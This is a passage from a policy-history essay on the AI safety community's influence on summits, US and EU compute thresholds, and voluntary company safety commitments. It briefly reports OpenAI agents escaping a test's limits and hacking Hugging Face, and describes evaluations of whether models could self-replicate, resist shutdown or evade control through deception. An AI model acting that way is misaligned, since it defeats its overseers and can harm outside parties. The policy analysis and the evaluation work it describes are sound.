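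Of Haas's four features, the community fits shared values well, since its members want to prevent catastrophe and protect future people. They also share a broad causal belief that developers may lose control of AI systems whose goals differ from the developers' own, although members disagree about how likely this is.

The AI safety community's tests of validity are weaker. Ahmed criticised its unreviewed research, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) noted her team's finding that members rely heavily on trust and reputation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. When *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked safety experts what mistakes their community had made, several named insularity and reliance on theoretical arguments.

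The AI safety community had no single policy aim. The Future of Life Institute wanted a pause, while other members worked for the companies it wanted to pause, or preferred government testing. Adler's nuclear strategists also had factions, but they agreed on limiting missile defences. Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), which applied Haas's concept to AI researchers as a whole, was more optimistic. Events in 2023 largely supported its argument that these researchers were likely to be persuasive because they had access to top decision-makers and had tried to set the terms of the debate early.

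Haas also asked whether members would withdraw if evidence undermined their causal beliefs. MIRI's staff abandoned their original goal when they came to think it was dangerous, but that change left them more worried. Ahmed wondered in the interview what people who expected disaster or utopia within three to five years would say when that time had passed. So far the evidence has shifted in their favour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped the limits of a test hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, as Onwurah's letter recounts. Such incidents make part of the theory testable, though they do not show that an AI could escape control permanently. The people who test models for governments and companies now come fairly close to an epistemic community in Haas's sense, but the wider movement around them is less unified.

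### Present harms, companies and donors

The dispute over priorities was years old by 2023. In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, had argued in the *New York Times* that worry about superintelligent machines distracted people from the discrimination that AI systems already caused. The pause letter revived the argument. Timnit Gebru, who had co-written the study of error rates in face analysis, and three other AI ethics researchers replied within days that the signatories had focused on imagined future systems and neglected the exploitation of workers, the use of people's data without permission and the concentration of power. Before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, charities and campaigners complained to Sunak that he had shut out the people whom AI already affected. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* reported that most of the civil society groups in town met at the British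 Library because they had not been invited to Bletchley. On the first day of the summit Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, asked in a speech in London whether losing health cover because of a faulty algorithm was not also existential for an older person.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, gave the most concrete version of this criticism in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. Governments once worried more about a "Cyber 9/11", a single devastating attack, than about the insecure software behind everyday theft and disruption. He feared that talk of extinction might divert effort in the same way. He still thought the summit was worthwhile and accepted that somebody should monitor existential risk.

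According to the chair's summary, participants replied that governments can deal with both kinds of risk. Some experimental evidence supports this. In a study published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. The finding does not settle the matter for governments, because ministers have limited time. Britain's white paper had already postponed legal duties for regulators in March 2023, before Sunak took up extreme risks, so the summit did not cause the delay, though it may have made it easier to defend.

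AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from major AI conferences and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. Officials who wanted advice on both had to approach two separate groups, and in 2023 the British government mostly approached safety researchers.

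Critics also suspected that companies were using the fear of extinction to promote their products and to obtain rules that would keep out competitors. Some donors had invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led its first investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. But the companies disagreed with one another, and Meta sent its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, to Bletchley to argue that the dangers were exaggerated. Warnings also came from people outside the companies, including Hinton, who had given up a job at Google to speak, and Bengio, a university professor.

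The agreements support the critics more than the motives of the people who signed the statement do. Governments kept voluntary testing, which the leading companies had already accepted, and left out the pause and compulsory safety checks, which would have cost the companies money. Safety researchers had asked for both kinds of measure, so their ideas got furthest where they did not conflict with the companies' interests.

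The complaint that the AI safety community relied on a narrow set of donors is partly right. Ahmed described a network of non-profits, think tanks and polling organisations that depended on a few philanthropies and technology billionaires, and whose members came mostly from computer science, mathematics and physics, with some from philosophy. Frazier counted lawyers, biologists and people from many countries among those who shared the network's concerns. Both accounts can be true, since the network's sympathisers were more varied than the people its donors paid.

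### The language of biological and cyber security

The community may also have succeeded because its members learned to talk about biological weapons and cyberattacks, which security officials already understood. In the declaration, countries said they were "especially concerned" about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and GCHQ's director advised the Taskforce. In the interview, Ahmed said AI safety advocates told policymakers that people could use large amounts of computing power to make bioweapons. She thought the danger was exaggerated because instructions were already online and an attacker would still need a laboratory.

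CSIS identified biosecurity as the easiest area for agreement because nearly all the countries at Bletchley had joined the Biological Weapons Convention (Israel has not). Cyberattacks were harder to agree on. Washington worries a great deal about Chinese hacking, but with Chinese delegates present, the discussion stayed on criminals and other non-state groups. Security language helped governments unite only against threats they did not pose to one another.

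The order of events in 2023 counts against this being the main explanation. The March white paper had already discussed biosecurity alongside existential risk, but little followed. Sunak called the summit after two months of famous scientists and company heads talking openly about extinction. At the summit, delegates thought current models were fairly easy to control and not an existential risk.

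Security language better explains which parts of the programme survived once politicians lost interest. The Seoul summit in May 2024 still concentrated on safety, and companies made commitments there. The organisers renamed the series the AI Action Summit for the Paris meeting in February 2025, where JD Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates he was not there to talk about AI safety. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

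Days later Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on serious crime, cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The Biden administration had announced the US AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to study demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

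In November 2023 Britain promised that its institute would explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control. When the institute was renamed, it dropped the ethicists' concerns but kept those of the safety researchers. In July 2025 the institute and its partners started a £15 million fund for alignment research. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, recommended pursuing safety through security policy in this way, provided that a policy genuinely serves both goals. Her example was the institute's monitoring of AI capabilities, which also helps a government defend itself. She also advised colleagues to have proposals ready for when an incident revived politicians' interest.

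### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

The next summit, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on economic development and wider access to AI. By that autumn, however, Britain had returned to the subject of Bletchley. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, planned to use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a global agreement on AI, and presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

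*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 29 November de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the institute's directors, wrote to Burnham that developers had no known way to ensure that a model consistently behaves as they intend. They also warned that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. Companies already used AI to develop new AI. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's judgement that existing methods have "significant limitations".

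Burnham told a parliamentary committee the next day that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He proposed a "Manchester Compact", which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) summarises in four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
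- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail is very close to the sentence in the 2015 Puerto Rico letter, but the wording is so ordinary that the similarity is only weak evidence of borrowing. The concern about self-improving AI is more distinctive. Safety researchers put it in the Asilomar principles in 2017. It was missing from the Bletchley Declaration, but it later passed fairly directly from experts to a head of government. In 2026 a prime minister gave it as his reason for seeking an international agreement, after a briefing from an institute that Sunak's government had set up partly on safety researchers' advice.

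Events also pushed him in this direction. AI companies reported that their systems were doing a growing share of research, and Burnham said that AI had apparently helped attackers break into the computers of the Department for Work and Pensions a week earlier. The concern has also influenced domestic spending, with £500 million in the latest budget for testing frontier AI, for cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

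The Compact is still a proposal abroad. The institute is due to publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), drawing on *Politico*, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. The G20 works by consensus, and all of its 19 member countries except Argentina, Mexico, South Africa and Russia were at Bletchley.

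## Computing-power thresholds in US and EU rules

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the American government about AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Less than six weeks later, EU negotiators agreed on extra duties for models above 10²⁵. The US and the EU both wanted these rules to cover only frontier AI, and both used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models counted. Safety researchers, company staff and academics had suggested the American figure in a paper that July.

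### Estimating a model's training compute

A developer can count the operations from the hardware or from the model. The hardware method multiplies the chips' speed by the time they run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of Nvidia's A100, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week.

Heim and Koessler prefer to count from the size of the model and the amount of data. In a standard language model, each token of training text (a word or part of a word) takes about six operations for every parameter, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Two of the six go into predicting the next token and four into correcting the parameters afterwards. Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

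6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Training Llama therefore took nearly four times as much computation as the EU threshold and less than two-fifths as much as the US threshold. The same computation would take 20,000 A100 chips ten weeks at full speed, and longer in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

The case for regulating by training compute rests on scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as its training compute grows. Developers also plan their compute in advance because it is so expensive, so a regulator can know the figure before the model exists. Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, excluding staff and experiments. Small companies and universities therefore fall well below the thresholds.

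### From compute research to *Frontier AI Regulation*

Researchers were interested in compute well before ChatGPT. OpenAI staff reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every few months. The Georgetown analysts then made compute the basis of their case for export controls. In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist at Harvard, described how inspectors could use records kept by the chips to verify that nobody was training a forbidden model.

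The field was very small. Heim and Koessler, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, could cite only four papers that discussed governing AI through compute and suggested thresholds, and Heim had co-written three of them.

The fourth was the July 2023 paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues 2023). Eight of its 24 authors listed an AI developer as an employer or affiliation (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab). The others came from universities, think tanks and a Washington law firm. Being listed as an author did not imply agreement with every claim, according to a note in the paper. The acknowledgements include Heim, as well as Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy.

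They argued that dangerous abilities can appear without warning during training, that a company cannot reliably stop people misusing a model after release, and that models can spread quickly through theft or open publication. Governments would therefore need safety standards, reports from developers, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly by licensing the release of a model or even its development.

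The threshold appears only in an appendix, as one option among several. The group made no definite recommendation, but suggested that a regulator could treat any broadly trained model above, for example, 10²⁶ operations as potentially dangerous, or exempt every model below that line. It also warned that better algorithms would produce more capable models with the same compute, and that someone could take an openly released model from just under the line and train it further. One possible remedy was to lower the threshold by a formula as newer models improved on standard tests, much as American laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation.

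### The 2023 executive order

The order (Federal Register, 2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks closely match those in the July paper.

| Subject | *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | Executive order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Non-experts could make new biological or chemical weapons | Non-experts could more easily make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
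| Cyberattacks | Unprecedented offensive abilities | Powerful attacks through automated discovery of software flaws |
| Escaping human control | "through means of deception and obfuscation" | "through means of deception or obfuscation" |
| Personalised disinformation | Included | Not in the definition |
| Threshold | 10²⁶, as an example | 10²⁶, until officials set another |
| Licences | An option | Nothing |

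The shared phrase about deception is too unusual to be a coincidence. Somebody who drafted the order had probably read the paper, or both texts borrowed from the same source. Either way, safety researchers had got their concern about losing control of AI into a legally binding US rule.

Companies training models above the threshold had to report their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, who held its weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make it misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report any computing cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to roughly 320,000 A100s in one data centre. Such a cluster could complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in about twelve days.

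The order left out licences and compulsory safety standards. Biden was relying on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry, and a licensing system would have needed Congress. The reporting rule placed little burden on companies at first. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the first public model to cross 10²⁶ was probably xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025.

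Parts of the order had other origins. It told cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. This built on an order President Trump signed in January 2021 about the identity of foreign cloud customers. The requirements on protecting model weights resembled promises leading companies had made to the White House that summer. Britain's summit was also approaching, and ChatGPT had made action on AI politically attractive. These pressures explain why Biden issued an order that autumn, but not why it contained a compute threshold.

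### RAND, Horizon and Open Philanthropy

Ben Buchanan, one of the Georgetown analysts who had joined the White House, worked on the order as special adviser on AI. According to records described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, hired him under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. This 1970 law lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month. Buchanan told the newspaper that he followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

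The evidence of influence on the order is strongest for RAND, which Matheny was running by 2023. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who had worked with Matheny in government, circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He testified to a Senate panel that September. In December, Politico reported that Alstott and colleagues had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for Section 4 of the order, which contains the thresholds. RAND's spokesman described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

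Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), quoted both accounts in a letter to Matheny and added that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony. The letter is partisan and presents the order as a plan to censor Americans, but some of the evidence came from RAND itself. Days before Biden signed the order, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

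In VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, Sella Nevo said that the small RAND centre he ran had not known about the order and had not affected its security rules. The centre worked mainly on biological threats, and Nevo had co-written a report on securing model weights. He thought the press coverage had a conspiratorial tone, because RAND has advised policymakers for decades.

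Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on AI, $10 million in May for biosecurity, and another $10.5 million in October. Matheny could decide how to spend the money. According to Open Philanthropy, he used the April gift to start a research fund and a training programme in technology policy. RAND's spokesman said strict guidelines prevent funders from influencing its findings. The October gift came in the same month as the order, so it is very unlikely to have paid for the advice.

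The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year posts in government and think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first fellows in 2022. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation of October 2023, found more than a dozen Horizon fellows in Washington. Four were in the offices of Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Richard Blumenthal, who were all working on AI, though Young's fellow worked mainly on biotechnology. Blumenthal was proposing licences for advanced AI, and his fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

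Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said that licences would entrench the few companies able to obtain them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which had ties to Open Philanthropy and its donors. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows had a conflict of interest when they wrote laws on subjects that mattered to their funders.

Those named gave detailed replies:

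- Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the organisation had not chosen or placed the fellows, and that rules on frontier models would burden rich companies and so help smaller ones.
- Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said the programme pursued no policy goals and did not select people for their views on AI risk. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 had said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity.
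- CSET said it had full control of its research and recommendations.
- Heinrich's and Blumenthal's offices said the senators made their own decisions.

The record supports a narrower claim than the critics make. RAND staff gave the White House advice and drafts, and some of their ideas became rules, but their licensing proposal did not. There is good evidence that Horizon had access but little that it influenced the thresholds, because most of the fellows in question worked in Congress, which passed no such law. Zwetsloot himself said that offices needed fellows because they had too few technical experts. Campos and Schiff describe the AI safety movement as led by elites rather than a mass movement, and that approach was well suited to a government short of specialists.

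### The EU negotiations

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 regulated uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, and had no rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute soon asked the EU to cover these models. National governments added provisions on them to their version in December 2022, and the European Parliament's version of June 2023 set rules for all foundation models, with no compute threshold.

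That autumn negotiators discussed imposing stricter duties on only the most powerful models. In November France, Germany and Italy objected. Their joint paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without penalties, and argued that the law should govern applications of AI rather than the technology itself. France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and held shares in it.

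The agreement of 8 December kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest ones for a few companies. All providers of general-purpose models must document them. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider may argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The three governments got part of what they wanted, since companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. President Macron complained that Europe would regulate things it no longer invented, but all the member states approved the text in February 2024.

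It is hard to tell who proposed the 10²⁵ threshold, because the talks were private. Negotiators had two precedents, the American order from a few weeks earlier and *Frontier AI Regulation* from July. The Commission explained that the threshold would cover the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, which suggests that officials set it to fit existing products. Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that safety advocates had mainly wanted the Act to cover general-purpose models. When the whole bill seemed about to fail, they ended up defending it alongside a broad civil society coalition, and shared in its unpopularity with industry and parties on the right.

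### Compute as a measure of risk

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude guide to risk. Models trained with more compute tend to make fewer prediction errors, models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk, but none of these relationships is exact. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

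Sara Hooker, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, became the best-known critic of the threshold it suggested. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker, then head of Cohere's research laboratory, argued that the relation between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changing too fast, for a fixed threshold to work.

By early 2025, algorithms had improved enough for a model under both thresholds to compete with the leading models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The calculation used for Llama gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version trained to reason, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming.

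Reasoning models also improve by working longer on each question, and counts of training operations leave that work out. The training that teaches them to reason is another difficulty. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, because fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) usually added about 1% more compute. They acknowledged that later improvements could raise a model's performance as much as five to twenty times more compute would, but thought regulators should detect these gains through testing. Since then, developers have used far more compute in the later stages. xAI indicated in July 2025 that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the main run. The AI Act's preamble counted these stages from the start, so its definition fits current training better.

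Defenders answer that regulators should use a threshold only to choose which models to examine, and should then set the company's duties based on tests of the model's abilities. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly places special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although a platform's size does not prove that it is harmful. Tests of ability are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them before training. Compute is also difficult to fake, and a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing a company's secrets.

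This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since a company can test its model and shed the extra duties. It does much less about dangerous models below the threshold, which are not selected for testing. The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission place a smaller model in the systemic-risk category on other evidence, such as its abilities or number of users. The Commission can also move the threshold, though the right direction is unclear. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while reasons to raise it include evidence that existing models are safe and falling prices, which bring more small companies over the threshold. If the compute in the largest runs keeps growing fourfold a year, as it did up to 2024, it will take only about 20 months to grow from the EU's threshold to the American one.

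### After the American order

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule the previous September but never finalized it. Shortly after the election, Leicht had blamed safety advocates for failing to protect the order from party politics. He thought they had asked for rules too early, when the costs were immediate and the dangers still hypothetical. He also thought their alarming claims about AI and biological weapons had damaged their credibility when later evidence proved weaker. He would have preferred them to focus on building institutions like the AI safety institutes.

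The 10²⁶ threshold survived in state law. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers above it to take safety precautions, partly because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed a milder law with the same threshold, which counts later training as well as the main run. Developers above the threshold must report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law in December 2025, to take effect in 2027.

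The idea also spread elsewhere. Romney had said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", and in April 2024 he and three other senators wrote a letter on catastrophic AI risk that cited the order's compute rule (U.S. Senate, 2024). Chinese scholars included training compute among the criteria for "critical AI" in their own draft law. South Korea and the EU have put a threshold into binding law. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places safety duties on AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a figure the government set by decree. The EU's duties began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Counting the EU's 27 members and South Korea, 28 states have now adopted the norm, less than half the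 number needed to reach Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point.

The debate in Washington in 2026 has been about whether states may regulate frontier developers at all and whether federal rules should be voluntary. Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025. The order relies on federal agency action and funding conditions and does not override the laws directly, so companies should keep obeying them, according to Alston & Bird's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Aiming to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025). Senator Ed Markey and a group of mostly Democratic colleagues introduced a bill to block the order. In Axios' *AI+ Government*, Markey called the order an "illegal power grab" and said he expected the courts to strike it down.

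In June 2026 Trump signed another order, on advanced models and cybersecurity. It encourages developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier outline, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order rules out licences or any requirement for approval. Officials will decide which models it covers through classified tests of what a model can do, rather than by a compute threshold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Critics of compute thresholds had long argued for measuring ability directly. But developers cannot run the classified tests themselves, and nobody can test a model before training it, so companies will learn later than they did under Biden's order whether the government considers their model a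 frontier one.

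## Company safety commitments, from the White House to Seoul

On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test new models for dangerous abilities and guard them against theft. In October the G7 put most of these promises into an international code of conduct. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies went further and promised to publish limits on risk and to stop work on any model they could not keep within them. None of the three texts is legally binding. AI companies and outside evaluators who worked with them had devised most of the practices before governments wrote them down.

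### Red-teaming, evaluations and scaling policies

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. Armed forces and computer security firms did it long before 2022, when Anthropic and DeepMind published research on red-teaming language models. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts probe GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do a particular dangerous thing. ARC Evals, which became the independent non-profit METR at the end of 2023, had early access to GPT-4 and checked whether it could gather resources, copy itself to other computers and resist shutdown. The group concluded that the version it tested could not.

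Under a responsible scaling policy, a company states which abilities would make a model too dangerous for its current safeguards, uses such tests to look for them during development, and promises to go no further if it finds them until it has stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first of these policies on 19 September 2023, with a scale of safety levels modelled on those of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse would reach level 3, and Anthropic would pause training if its level 3 safeguards were not ready. The company credited ARC Evals with insights behind the policy, and a week later ARC Evals published a general case for such policies. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened.

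### The White House pledges and the Hiroshima code

The seven companies at the White House were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight pledges, which cover red-teaming, information sharing, security, rewards for people who report flaws, labels for AI-generated images and sound, public reports on each model, research on social risks, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. Officials presented them as a stopgap until regulations came into force. The pledges that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than any released by then, so they did not cover GPT-4 or Claude 2.

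The companies agreed to examine how models might help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether models could "self-replicate". Self-replication is the most distinctive item, because few people outside AI safety circles treated it as something to test. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 for it a few months earlier. The White House has not published its drafts, so it isn't known who proposed the item, but the idea clearly came from AI safety researchers.

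The companies also pledged to set up or join a forum for sharing safety standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI then founded the Frontier Model Forum, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. Eight more companies signed on to the pledges that September, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records.

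Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 and ran the talks, called the Hiroshima AI Process. Over the summer, OECD staff surveyed the G7 governments about generative AI and wrote the background report. Ministers met on the subject, and less than two months later, on 30 October, the G7 leaders issued a statement welcoming guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers (GovInfo, 2023).

The officials worked that fast partly because they had a text to copy. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reproduces several White House passages almost word for word. Under both documents, developers should test whether their systems could help with cyberattacks, while remembering that "such capabilities could also have useful defensive applications", and should run insider-threat programmes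 that match the protection of companies' "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* described the code as a way to extend the White House commitments beyond the United States, which a company that had already accepted them would want.

| Subject | White House, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
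| Testing | Companies "commit" to it | Organisations "should" do it | Companies "will" assess risks |
| Models that copy themselves | Test for this | Also test for models that train other models | Not mentioned |
| Bias and privacy | Research on both | Research on both, with measures to protect personal data | Only "societal risks" |
| When to stop | Nothing | Avoid development or use that poses "substantial risks" | Stop if safeguards cannot keep risks below the company's limits |

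The G7 code weakened the companies' duties, from giving certain dangers "significant attention" to giving them attention "as appropriate". It also widened the subject matter to include human rights, disinformation, copyright and the environment, which are closer to the concerns of ethicists and digital-economy officials than to those of the safety researchers. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, found that the code fitted closely with G7 members' existing policies, which helps to explain the quick agreement.

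The governments' only addition was a promise to develop monitoring tools with the OECD. Japan also formed a group of countries that support the process. The group had 49 members at its launch in May 2024 and more than 50 a year later. That is fairly near Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of about 64 states, although joining requires almost nothing of a government.

### Seoul and the promise to stop

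Britain brought the scaling policies into diplomacy. Before the Bletchley summit, it asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies and listed "responsible capability scaling" first among nine practices in its own guide. Britain and South Korea then secured the Seoul commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, with thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep the risk below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

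This is the logic of Anthropic's 2023 policy without its numbered levels. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Anna Makanju of OpenAI likened the commitments to her company's Preparedness Framework, and Beth Barnes, founder of METR, welcomed them as a step towards international "red lines". The Chinese company Zhipu signed the commitments, but China was not among the 27 countries that signed the ministers' statement at the same summit.

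The text leaves most of the discretion to the companies. They choose their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judge whether a model has crossed one. They may also change their approach if they publicly explain why. In the ministers' statement, the 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds would have given companies an outside standard to meet, but none have followed.

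The Seoul text condenses the White House pledges into a single paragraph of "current best practices". It calls for red-teaming against "severe and novel threats" and drops the references to discrimination and privacy, a sign that the ethicists had lost influence.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

The Seoul deadline probably led several companies to publish safety frameworks. The number of signatories had grown to 20 by early 2025, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks that March. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written theirs before Seoul. The other nine, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, published theirs afterward, most of them in the days before the Paris summit of February 2025.

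The frameworks vary in strictness. Meta set its limits at models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that only made one easier might pass. In July 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, scored no company above 35%, and the Future of Life Institute gave none better than a C+. Both groups campaign for stronger rules, so they set high standards, but companies could have scored better on many items by publishing more.

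In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025), a university team led by Jennifer Wang scored 16 companies on their White House pledges, based on what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that a company had disclosed nothing the researchers could credit, so outsiders had no way to check the promise, though a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about security.

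The OECD opened its reporting framework for the Hiroshima code in February 2025, 15 months after the G7 promised monitoring tools. Twenty organisations filed reports in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NTT. They answered questions on risk, security, transparency and governance, and the OECD published the answers without verifying them. Its staff found that adversarial testing was common and that tools for labelling AI-generated content were much less developed. Officials can use the reports to compare the practices companies are willing to describe, but can't tell from them whether a company has done what it described.

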